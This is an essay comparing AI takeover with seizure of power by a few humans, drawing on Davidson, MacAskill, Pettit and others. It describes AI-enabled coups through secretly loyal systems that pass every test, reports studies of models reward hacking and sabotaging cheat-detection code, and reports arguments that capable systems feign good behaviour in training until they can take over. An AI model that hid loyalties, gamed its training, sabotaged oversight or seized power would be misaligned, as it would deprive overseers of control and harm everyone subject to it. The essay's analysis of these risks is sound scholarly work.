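Moorhouse and MacAskill find little sign so far that great wealth makes people more generous, though it might, since they would run out of things to buy for themselves. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income.

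Their main argument covers two views of morality. If moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, those answers may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there are no such answers, people will start from different feelings, reflect in different ways and have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Two people could both decide that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best, or what sort of brain should have it.

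This is a particular problem for the hope that humans will agree with each other after reflection while AI systems reach different views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is less likely than either general disagreement or convergence that includes many AI systems. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to exactly the same ideal. The best arguments might lead everyone there, or the best experiences might have some quality that makes anyone who has them recognise their value, but both could influence AI systems as well as people.

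A defender of the second premise can answer that people need to agree only on avoiding terrible futures and building decent ones, not on an ideal. That answer is fair if a decent future is worth nearly as much as the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill instead assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available.

One commenter replying to Carlsmith is more hopeful about convergence, and suspects that people use moral theories mainly to justify their instincts. On this view, someone who gained enormous power might change her theory if it led to monstrous conclusions, and her instincts would be much like everyone else's. Another commenter doubts that anyone can learn to handle unlimited power except among equals. If that is true, the same person would reflect less well as a dictator than as an ordinary citizen, however good the advisers were.

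Will MacAskill has become more optimistic about how well the future is likely to go. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and compromise raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. In his summary of the essay, he adds the large caveat that his optimism leaves aside the risk of futures containing vast amounts of suffering.

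An average like this doesn't show how much it matters who is in control. Suppose ten equally likely rulers would create futures worth 0.1 on average. If each would create a future worth 0.1, it makes no difference which of them takes power. If one would create a future worth 1 and the other nine would create nothing of value, it makes an enormous difference. The more a good future resembles a small target that most people would miss, the more likely the second case is.

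### Dividing what people can't agree on

People who never agree might still make what philosophers call moral trades. For example, a woman who cares about recycling might offer to stop dropping litter if her neighbour, who hates litter, starts to recycle. Both would then think the world is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral trade is the most likely route to a nearly ideal future.

The gains could be much larger in space. Suppose 1,000 galaxies are within reach, including the Milky Way. Conservationists want to leave nature untouched, and they place 90% of the value on the Milky Way and 10% on the other 999 galaxies combined. Settlers want as many happy people as possible and count every galaxy equally. At first, each group owns half of every galaxy.

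| Arrangement | Share of what conservationists want | Share of what settlers want |
|---|---|---|
| Each group owns half of every galaxy | 50% | 50% |
| Conservationists take the Milky Way and settlers take the rest | 90% | 99.9% |
| The same trade, but the majority bans the kinds of lives settlers value most | 90% | 10% |
| The same trade, but a third group owns ten galaxies and carries out a threat | 90% | −1.1% |
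| Conservationists own everything | 100% | 0% |

The trade gives both groups nearly everything they want, although they still disagree completely about what galaxies should be used for. Superintelligence could make such trades easier to find and contracts easier to enforce.

A small minority would do less well. If the settlers began with only 1% of every galaxy, they could offer their share of the Milky Way, which is worth 0.9 percentage points to the conservationists. In return, the conservationists would give up at most another 9% of the distant galaxies. The settlers would end up with ten times their original share, but only a tenth of what they wanted. They could get nearly everything only if the conservationists cared very little about distant galaxies.

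The gain also disappears if both groups want the same resources. If the conservationists valued every galaxy equally, neither side would have anything to offer and both would stay at 50%, unless they found a use that suited them both. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that such conflicts will become common. Most desires can be satisfied as people get richer, so the very rich may be left with those that can't, such as a collector's wish to own more galaxies. Groups with similar values can find it harder to trade than groups with different values. Two religions that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

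A ban can destroy most of the value without changing who owns anything. In the table, what remains legal is assumed to be worth only a tenth as much to the settlers. MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which someone who cared only about pleasure might see as a ban on the best things money can buy. The majority may support the ban even if they gain little from it, simply because they dislike what the minority wants.

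Threats can do even more damage. In the table, a third group demands more territory from the settlers and, when they refuse, fills its own ten galaxies with suffering. If the settlers think a galaxy of suffering is 100 times as bad as a happy galaxy is good, those ten outweigh all 989 of theirs. The settlers might avoid this by giving in, but they would lose resources and encourage more threats.

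In 2023, Yudkowsky added a warning of this kind to Arbital's account, crediting Thomas Cederborg with the observation. Suppose people negotiate about the future knowing that a randomly chosen person will rule if talks fail. Suppose also that 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, that the other 99% would create heaven, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For each of the 99%, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. An empty universe, valued at 0, would be better for them, so the 1% could demand everything. Yudkowsky concluded that negotiations must not start from the assumption that a random person will rule if they fail, and that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, shouldn't try to build the system.

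Moral trade can let a good idea that few people hold influence the outcome, but only if at least one of those people has something to bargain with. If one person owns everything, no trade is possible. Suppose one person in a hundred would reach the best moral view after reflection. If 1,000 people chosen at random share control, the chance that at least one of them would reach it is more than 99.99%. The chance is just under 10% with ten people and 1% with a single ruler. These figures treat rulers as a random sample of humanity, which is probably too generous to anyone who has seized power.

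## Rule by a few people compared with rule by AI

A person or AI system that seizes power over the world is likely to be unusual for its kind, so comparing the average human with the average AI doesn't settle which would be the worse ruler. In the three-value model, if narrow control (*n*) has a lower value than loss of control (*m*), then keeping humans in control makes things worse whenever those humans are a small group who took power for themselves.

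### Whether one person's control is human control

The official who commands the cooling fleet has deliberate control of the climate, and nobody else does. Whether humans control the climate therefore depends on whether "humans" means at least one person or people in general.

The priority claim means something different on each reading. If the priority is control by people in general, a dictatorship already fails the test, which contradicts the idea that it matters less which humans are in charge. The claim is controversial only if one person's control is enough. It then implies that protecting the official's rule from an AI system would be worth a lot, even if nobody else ever gets a say.

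That isn't obvious. Suppose an AI system took the fleet from her and sprayed in whatever way gave the best harvests worldwide. Humans would lose their last control over the climate, but almost everyone would eat better. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales similarly distinguishes between a cruel dictator losing control of a society and its citizens losing democratic control of it.

A dictator might also have less control than it seems. A commenter on Davidson's post observes that any human who takes over the world will rely on AI for most of what they see, decide and do. A dictator's AI systems could have aims of their own and keep her in office because foreign governments prefer to negotiate with a person. If they carried out only the orders that suited them, humans would have lost control, though she may not know it. She is in control only if the systems would also obey an order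 that went against their aims.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Coups have always needed helpers, and the helpers can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let someone seize power without human helpers. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, that person has far fewer people to win over. The report describes three ways this could happen.

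A head of state could equip the army and civil service with AI systems that obey her personally. A human officer who swears an oath to the constitution may disobey an illegal command, or at least hesitate long enough for others to organise against it, but a system built to follow one leader would carry it out without delay.

The loyalty could also be secret. A few people at an AI company might train its systems to serve them while behaving normally in every test. Governments would then install the systems in ministries and armed forces, believing they had bought an ordinary product. Companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, so a system with a hidden loyalty might pass it on to its successors.

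Finally, a small group could keep the strongest systems for itself. If those systems speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival can close. The group would have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while the courts, the press and the opposition had only older systems or none.

These routes can reinforce one another, since exclusive access makes it easier to hide a loyalty and a hidden loyalty makes it easier to gain control of an army. 80,000 Hours argues that once AI runs much of the economy, the government and the military, the goals people build into it will largely shape the future, so whoever picks them could end up making all the important decisions. This might happen without a coup. Hadshar told the interviewer Qureshi that an elite with much better AI than everyone else could gain extreme power without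 any dramatic end to democracy. Elections would continue but might stop mattering.

### Davidson's argument that AI rule might be less bad

Davidson first compares how humans and AI systems acquire their characters. Evolution favoured selfishness when people could get away with it, and sometimes cruelty. Upbringing corrects some of this, but parents and teachers can't read a child's thoughts and miss much of what she does. AI developers can watch a system throughout its training and choose what to reward. The system first learns from a huge amount of text, including plenty of human malice. People then rate its answers, and further training strengthens whatever they rate highly, which is mostly helpfulness, honesty and kindness. Davidson expects mistakes, especially once systems are clever enough to make raters think their work is better than it is. But he points out that human evolution involved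 no attempt at all to reward only good behaviour.

Concern for their reputation may give AI companies an extra reason to make their systems behave well. One reply to Davidson compares AI developers to restaurant chains, which often treat customers better than a small owner does because they have more reputation to lose. Another adds that when one copy of an AI system misbehaves, people also blame the company and the system's millions of other copies.

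Davidson expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than the average person, but the average system wouldn't be the one to take over the world. People know roughly how much human values vary, and that most humans like friendship, games and love. They know much less about the values of future AI, so there is more room for awful surprises. If the only systems to seize power were those with awful values, AI rulers could be worse than human ones.

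Davidson then corrects this picture, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how willing they are to break rules and override other people, and only partly on what they want the power for. If developers try to make a system both kind and corrigible, it might learn only the kindness. Some researchers think corrigibility is unnatural for a capable mind to learn, so it could fail for reasons unrelated to kindness. In that case, a takeover would be strong evidence that the system won't accept correction, but only moderate evidence that it has bad values.

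The connection is probably closer among humans. Davidson suspects that a person who would take over the world for themselves and a few friends is self-obsessed, manipulative and callous. He grants that such people often do harm for practical reasons, and that a secure ruler with unlimited wealth would have fewer such reasons. But humans also hurt each other out of sadism or revenge. An AI system with strange goals would have no motive for that, and developers will try not to give it one.

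He adds that an AI capable of taking over would be too competent to cause certain disasters by accident, such as by mishandling threats between great powers. This advantage is small if human rulers follow AI advice. On balance, he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than takeover by a few people, though he calls his piece a rough research note.

### The selection effect in numbers

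Davidson's first picture and his corrected one can lead to opposite conclusions, as some invented numbers show. Suppose every possible ruler has a score for how good their values are, and the scores follow bell curves. Human scores average 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. AI scores have a higher average, 0.5, but also a larger standard deviation, 2, because so little is certain about them.

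| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| Average among rulers, if everyone scoring below −1 seizes power | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Average among rulers, if the most willing 16% seize power | −1.2 | −0.4 |

In the third row, only bad values lead to takeover. The AI curve is wider and extends much further below −1, so the AI rulers are worse than the human rulers even though the typical AI is better than the typical human.

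In the last row, who seizes power depends on a separate trait, willingness to seize it. The correlation between this willingness and bad values is 0.8 in humans and 0.3 in AI. The most willing 16% of a group are on average about 1.5 standard deviations more willing than its typical member. Multiplying this by the correlation and by the spread of values gives how far their average values fall below the group's. For humans this is 1.5 × 0.8 × 1, or 1.2. For AI it is 1.5 × 0.3 × 2, or 0.9, which lowers the average from 0.5 to −0.4.

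The AI rulers become worse again if their correlation is above about 0.56, or if it stays at 0.3 but the average AI score starts below about −0.3. So someone who doubts that training will make AI kind can accept everything Davidson says about selection and still reject his conclusion.

Bell curves have no lowest point, which may make the AI average too low. A system that cares nothing for people might kill everyone and leave a universe with nothing of value, but it would have no reason to fill it with suffering. If such a universe scores −1.5 and no AI system does worse, the AI average in the third row rises from −2.2 to −1.4, slightly better than the human figure.

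### Whether the kindness would last

Davidson has a serious reservation about his own argument. He based it on systems whose final training concentrated on being helpful, harmless and honest, but he expects later systems to learn mostly from tasks scored by a computer program, such as games, programming and AI research. Such training rewards whatever gets the task done. A system might come to want steady progress and well-organised code, and to dislike a clock that shows the task running late. If it took over, it might use much of the universe for something people would find pointless.

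He still expects some kindness to survive and produce a lot of value. How much kindness survives might depend on the system's job, since an AI counsellor would get far more training in kindness than an AI that plans deliveries. He suggests letting a programming system practise in a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers and people sometimes grade how decently it behaves.

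A commenter known as evhub, replying under Davidson's post, thinks the reservation decides the matter. In evhub's view, Davidson would be right if alignment turned out to be easy, as it might if developers kept to learning from text plus a little human feedback. But evhub expects much more training on results, which makes alignment harder. When Davidson asked whether this affected only the chance of a takeover or also how bad one would be, evhub answered that it affected both. In the invented example, this would lower the average AI score before any selection takes place.

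Another commenter goes further and argues that good behaviour during training is almost no evidence of a very capable system's goals. Whatever its goals, behaving well gets the system high scores and keeps it safe until it has a chance to take over, so a kind system and one waiting for that chance would behave the same way in training. On this view, a takeover would be no reason to think worse of the system's values, because they were almost certainly bad all along.

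Commenters also argued about whether the friendliness of Claude, Anthropic's AI, is genuine or only a role it plays on instruction. One said that someone who plays the same role in every relevant situation has become that person. Another replied that users can get Claude to play quite different characters with a few lines of text. No AI system has had real power over the world, so neither commenter could point to a test of how Claude would behave with it.

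Davidson thinks that even if training goes wrong, AI will care about things people can at least recognise, because humans and AI divide the world into similar concepts. A critic objected that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. Someone else replied that this shows AI may not care about what people tell it to care about, which is different from caring about things people can't put into words. The critic accepted this, and granted that in simple cases researchers can usually work out what a system learned to do, for example, to identify measuring rulers instead of tumours. The critic expected stranger goals in more complex systems, but called this only an intuition.

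One commenter notes that alignment work makes a difference mainly in cases where alignment would otherwise just barely fail. An AI system from one of those cases is more likely than most to have kept some human values. For people deciding whether to work on alignment, the relevant *m* may therefore be higher than the average over all AI takeovers, which would help Davidson's side.

### Extinction and distant galaxies

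An AI ruler seems more likely than a human one to kill everybody. One of Davidson's critics argues that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, because most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, such as being loved, admired or, in the worst cases, feared by everyone.

Another commenter answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler's need for other people's cooperation limited what he could do. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he liked better, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. AI companions could be funnier, braver and friendlier than any human, so a dictator who wanted company wouldn't necessarily want people. The critic guessed that most rulers would still prefer humans, and thought that the survival of even a few oppressed people would be vastly better than extinction, since their lives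 could later improve.

A human tyrant might also interfere with less of the universe than an AI would. One reply suggests that power-seekers care intensely about their surroundings and very little about other galaxies. The places the dictator sees every day would then be terrible, places that messages could easily reach would be somewhat better, and most of the universe would be fine. But plenty of people hold strong and ugly views about how strangers ought to live. Another commenter noted that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physically possible would have a use for distant matter and no reason to leave it to anyone else.

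### Experiments on the values of AI

Early experiments in which language models played economic games gave Davidson some support. A commenter on the original version of his post collected several. In one, the models played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for human participants. In another, successive generations of AI players could give to one another and see how others had recently behaved. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably became generous, while groups of GPT-4o ended up giving nothing. Developers have long since replaced these models and, as the commenter says, the models had nothing to lose because they had no use for the money.

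*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper, examined how training a system in one kind of bad behaviour affects its character. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code contained security flaws that the answer didn't mention. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or hostile to humans, and some proposed killing its opponents. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

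When the researchers instead used equally flawed code that users had requested for a computer security class, the hostility disappeared. It had apparently come from what the training examples implied about the model's character. This weakens Davidson's point that AI is unlikely to be cruel, although the model was hostile only in conversation. Its hostile answers resembled those of a film villain rather than something alien, perhaps because language models learn from text that is full of villains.

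In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested something closer to the automated training that worries Davidson. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks in which cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheats, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. Training it afterwards on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

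These results bear on the correlation in the invented example. A low correlation for AI means that a system can break rules without having bad values in general. In both experiments, one kind of bad conduct spread to others, which suggests a higher correlation, though neither experiment measured it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence for a lower one, because they broke rules on a large scale but seemed to want a passing score and only rarely to deceive anyone. The remedy also suggests that the correlation isn't fixed, and that developers might lower it by changing how they describe a task.

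### Evidence about malevolent rulers

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people "malevolent" if they score very high on at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and turned on his old friends. After a group of men tried to kill Hitler in 1944, he had their executions filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again.

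People like this may be overrepresented among leaders, because they tend to crave power and some of their traits help them get it. Those who combine cruelty with self-control are probably the most dangerous. They are probably also the hardest to study, because psychologists mostly find psychopaths in prisons, and the careful ones tend to stay out of prison.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Historians look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and may overlook it in those who did good. Political instability or extreme ideology may explain the worst atrocities better than anyone's personality does. They also list some fairly benevolent autocrats, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew.

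An autocrat's personal qualities seem to matter. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths is more or less random, so a change in a country's growth rate afterwards suggests that the leader mattered. They found such changes after the deaths of autocrats, but no clear effect after the deaths of democratic leaders. This is evidence about economic growth, not directly about cruelty. A study of American presidents that Althaus and Baumann cite is more relevant to cruelty. It found that presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

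Dark traits are not very rare in the general population. According to *What is malevolence*, an essay on defining and measuring them, psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2% of people. About 3% of those who took an online test of dark traits gave answers that the essay would consider concerning in someone with significant influence over very powerful AI. In a related study of more than 37,000 people, over 16% agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they themselves had to suffer too. However, people who choose to take a test of their dark traits are not a random sample, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than hurting someone.

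A rare trait can become fairly common among rulers if it helps people reach the top. Suppose 1% of people are cruel enough to be terrible rulers, and these people are eleven times as likely as anyone else to gain absolute power. They would then make up 10% of absolute rulers, compared with 1% if they had no advantage. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, estimates that roughly 1% to 10% of the people most likely to end up controlling very powerful AI are this cruel.

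### Whether a ruler would soften, die or be replaced

Herd is optimistic about the rest of them. He debated the question with a writer called cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*. According to cousin_it, rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians but horrible to the Congolese, who had no way to hold him to account. An AI adviser wouldn't restrain such a ruler, because rulers have always liked yes-men and would want an AI that flattered them too. The flattery might gradually lead him to see other people as less important, or even less real.

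Herd responds in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (artificial superintelligence) by arguing that most of the suffering under past rulers came from greed, fear and ignorance. Leopold wanted rubber, and Russian nobles squeezed their serfs hardest when they faced ruin themselves. (Herd admits that everything he knows about this period comes from asking AI systems.) In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. Herd argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need anyone's labour or land, and would have an adviser with no reason to lie. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one secure ruler at 90–99%.

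That estimate depends heavily on the ruler becoming wiser through reflection. It therefore also depends on reflection leading different people to similar values, which is doubtful. Herd describes his guesses as unreliable and would rather nobody built superintelligence until people understand it better. He defends rule by one person mainly because he thinks it is less dangerous than giving everyone an AI powerful enough to take over the world.

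Several readers doubted that comfort makes people better. One asked what would happen to a three-year-old who got whatever he wanted from an AI and never faced a difficulty unless he asked for one. He might become a decent person, but nothing would push him to. Another noted that people who are rich and safe still worry about what others think of them, and that a ruler with the same worry might try to control what everyone believes. Herd agreed this was a concern, though he thought the easiest way for a ruler to become popular would be to give people what they want.

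People under a ruler who never softens can still hope for change when the ruler dies. Within a month of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed over a million prisoners. Colleagues can also remove a living ruler, as Khrushchev's did in 1964. A commenter on Davidson's post lists similar weaknesses as advantages of a human tyrant over an AI one. Humans sleep, want to be loved, have only one body for an assassin to target, and leave children who may turn out kinder. Another commenter replied that someone in command of very advanced AI might escape nearly all these weaknesses by stopping their own ageing and using machines that never tire to protect them.

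For the same reason, commenters disagreed about whether people could recover more easily from a human takeover than from an AI takeover. One thought they could in all but the worst cases, because outsiders can still change a human ruler's mind. Another asked why the ruler wouldn't just ask an AI how to make their power permanent. The first commenter agreed that many rulers would, but still thought a human would be easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligence. This is most plausible in the early years, before the ruler has had time to become harder to kill or persuade.

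The value of rule by a few people may depend on whether control broadens before the regime becomes permanent. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the ruler shares power, dies or loses office in a way that leads to broad control, and a 1% chance that the ruler makes the regime permanent. The chance that broad control comes first is then about 50%, however long the ruler might live. If technology raises the yearly chance of permanence to 4%, the chance that broad control comes first falls to about 20%. Suppose also that broad control is worth 0.6, as before, and a permanent dictatorship −0.2. Ignoring the years before either outcome, narrow control is worth 0.2 in the first case and −0.04 in the second. A world run by AI and worth 0 would therefore be worse than the first dictatorship and slightly better than the second.

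## Whether human choice has value apart from its results

All these comparisons measure the value of control by the future it leads to, but many people think control also matters in itself. A thought experiment can separate the two ideas. Suppose humanity is about to spend a thousand years deciding what to do with the future. Before the debate begins, an AI system correctly predicts the decision and builds exactly the world people would have chosen. Everyone is well, and nobody wants to change anything. The three-value model scores this future the same as the one people would have made for themselves, so anyone who thinks it is worse must see some value in the choosing.

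A less intrusive guardian would let people hold the debate and build the world themselves. It could overrule them at any moment but never would, because it would agree with everything they decided. People would make every choice, but only because the guardian let them.

### What a perfect guardian takes away

In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Sean Donahue considers government by an AI system that makes better decisions than any humans could, alone or together. He argues that the most popular objections to rule by the wise don't apply to such a government. But he thinks it would leave a people, as opposed to separate individuals, without the chance to build a record of moral achievement.

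The treaty that protects the ozone layer is probably an achievement of this kind. If a machine guardian had quietly repaired the ozone layer in 1987, sunlight would be just as safe today, but humanity could take no pride in the repair. But an achievement requires a real chance of failure, and failures harm people. A man with skin cancer might reasonably prefer that a machine had prevented his illness, even if humanity then got no credit for protecting the ozone layer.

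Donahue's answer also doesn't explain what is wrong with the guardian that never intervenes, since people under it achieve everything themselves. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) offers an explanation through an account of freedom that Pettit traces to the Roman republic. He says a free person is not subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

Pettit argues that people are free only if no one can take away their options at will. He reaches this view by criticizing two others. Thomas Hobbes thought that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they want, but then a prisoner could free himself by learning to love his cell. Isaiah Berlin avoided this problem by comparing options to doors, all of which must be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit objects that if a doorkeeper can shut the doors at will,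 people who walk through them do so by permission.

Someone with power over others can make them less free without being cruel or even being noticed. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit says this gives her latitude rather than liberty. A person who learns of such a power only years later was still under it at the time, so even a secret guardian would make people less free.

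Power does not dominate people if they can control how it is used. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) imagines a superintelligence that asks people what they want, listens to their debates and then carries out their wishes. He thinks it would still dominate them. A government must give its citizens reasons they accept, and citizens who reject those reasons must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would be like the pets of a kind owner.

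A guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone doesn't satisfy Sparrow either, because the machine still could if it wanted to. Its design would have to make such a wish impossible, which he doubts anyone could achieve. He also points out that a machine with permanently fixed motives might keep a mistaken idea of what is good for people.

Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, identifies a further problem: theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly similar in intelligence. Citizens can contest a new tax because they can follow the case for it. If they are in the position of Conitzer's ants, a right to hear the guardian's reasons won't help them much.

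In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that nobody could overthrow God. By Sparrow's reasoning, even people who would like a perfectly good God to exist should hope that there isn't one. Luck also compares two futures. In one, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence that can't act against human interests. Its inventions make people decadent and fearful, and these people eventually destroy or subjugate all other sentient life in the galaxy and beyond. In the other, the superintelligence can act against human interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while leaving a good ruler able to step in when that is right, though he isn't confident that a superintelligence would be such a ruler.

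His example shows that other things can matter more than freedom from domination, but not that losing this freedom does no harm. The guardian that never intervenes has no atrocity to prevent, so people give up the freedom and get only a safeguard they turn out not to need.

Luck also compares the guardian to parents, who have uncontrolled power over their children and probably ought to have it. He grants that adults are different. Parental power is also supposed to end when children grow up. A mother who kept legal authority over her son until he was fifty would be taking something from him, even if she never refused him anything.

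### Whether a human dictator is any better

If the guardian is objectionable because people depend on its will, a dictator is objectionable for the same reason. The farmer whose rains have failed depends on the will of whoever commands the cooling fleet, whether that is an official or a machine. On Pettit's account, he has the same complaint in both cases, and nothing in that account gives him a reason to help the official keep her fleet.

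The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, offers a rival account. He thinks people's deeper complaint is about subordination, or ranking below another person, and he holds that only natural persons in a real relationship can subordinate one another. He suggests that people's dislike of subordination derives from the pecking orders of other social animals. A machine has no place in a pecking order. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but someone who agreed with him could object more to being ruled by a human official than by a machine.

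Competition fits these accounts even less well. In Pettit's view, only an agent that knows it has the power to interfere can dominate anyone. If rival states all spray too much because none of them dares to stop first, no one controls the result. Pettit treats obstacles that nobody controls as limits on what people can do, which is a different problem from domination.

The value of self-rule seems to support control shared by many people, but the claim that human control matters more than which humans hold it needs a reason to prefer even one person's rule to a machine's. Defenders of the claim could borrow one from Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, while the country was still under American sovereignty. He said he would rather see it run like hell by Filipinos than like heaven by Americans, because Filipinos could always change a bad Filipino government.

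Part of Quezon's answer is about belonging. Many colonies came under brutal local rulers after independence, and few of their people asked the colonial power to return. Those people seem to have cared that their ruler was one of them, even when they had no vote. A human dictator would likewise be the same species as her subjects, and her actions would be part of human history.

Shared humanity is a weak tie, however. Filipinos shared a country, a long struggle for independence, and resentment of people who treated them as inferiors. Belonging to the same species as a cruel master has seldom consoled the people in his power, such as the Roman slaves whose position gave Pettit's tradition its word for domination.

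The other part of Quezon's answer, that people can win their power back, is stronger. In February 1986, huge crowds filled a highway in Manila, much of the army changed sides, and the dictator Ferdinand Marcos fled after four days. Pettit allows that social norms, or the fear of being shunned, may also be enough to restrain powerful people without any law. A ruler who wants to be admired is open to this pressure, but a machine might not be.

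Human officials can also make a regime less harsh. Sparks and Jayaram, who write about governments that automate their decisions, suggest that letting officials use discretion in applying the law might be important to non-domination or social equality. A citizen can plead with a clerk who can bend a rule, but a dictator who replaced her clerks and soldiers with obedient AI would remove the people who might bend a rule or change sides. Quezon's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer a dictator who could still fall, but it is much weaker when the dictator has made her rule permanent.

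### Why the choosers should be human

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that human control is special. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that people's descendants would never have shared their values, even without AI. Human cultures vary enormously and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years would now. People might then live to see descendants who disagree with them about almost everything and have more power than they do.

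Hanson grants that the most dramatic fear, that one AI system suddenly improves itself and takes over, differs from this in some ways. Change would come faster, and a single system would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. The descendants would also be made of metal, but he asks whether that can matter so much. When he raised this online, most people said they worried far more about AI than about future humans, because humans would surely share more of their values. He thought they couldn't explain why. One reader objected that everybody dies in the AI scenario, an important difference that Hanson had passed over.

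In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson recommends freeing artificial descendants to adapt to their new worlds and "choose what they will become". In Carlsmith's summary, Hanson accuses people who fear AI of treating it as an outsider and wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this accusation implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

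Change in human values across generations is a serious problem for anyone who wants the future to keep today's values, because such a person would have to object to her own great-grandchildren's values as well as to AI's. It is less of a problem for the priority claim, which requires only that people can go on choosing, even if they choose differently from their ancestors. But that defence leaves Hanson's question open, because if the choosers can have unfamiliar values, they could presumably be AI systems.

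In an earlier post that *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* discusses, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AI systems would make good successors. He proposed counting a system as good if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0, the future under a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as the future with aligned AI.

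Christiano gives a strange example of a system that might deserve the future even though nobody aligned it. People simulate a planet like Earth on a computer until intelligent life evolves there, then show the inhabitants the real world and hand it over. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and none would need to gamble on building aligned AI. Each could first test whether its simulated people would be equally generous, so that selfish civilisations gained nothing. Christiano calls the plan hideously impractical. He uses it to argue that a civilisation's value probably doesn't depend on details such as the size of its planet, and that at least some beings nobody aligned would therefore deserve the future.

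Christiano doesn't think that most AI would be a good successor to humanity. People who feel happy for their AI descendants tend to compare them to children, but he thinks corporations are just as accurate a comparison. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the galaxies, maximising something like profit. He also warns that people who sympathise with an AI system can confuse whether it deserves kind treatment with whether its goals are good. It might deserve kindness and still want things that would make a terrible future. Companies may soon be able to build systems that are better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who argued against giving them power would look like a monster.

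Dan Faggella uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and so valuable in its own right that people should be glad to let it take over. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), suggests that such a successor should be conscious, since a universe without consciousness might be a total loss. He would also like there to be many distinct individuals who care about art, philosophy and science for more than their usefulness. None of this is guaranteed. Human music, for instance, may be a by-product of how the brain works, and a system built solely for one goal might have nothing like it.

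Alexander still feels some resistance when all the conditions are met. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, individual and more advanced than humans, but he thinks people should fight them anyway. He explains this by basic rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept a successor that didn't replace people by force. These rights aren't specific to humans, so the aliens would be equally entitled to resist a human fleet.

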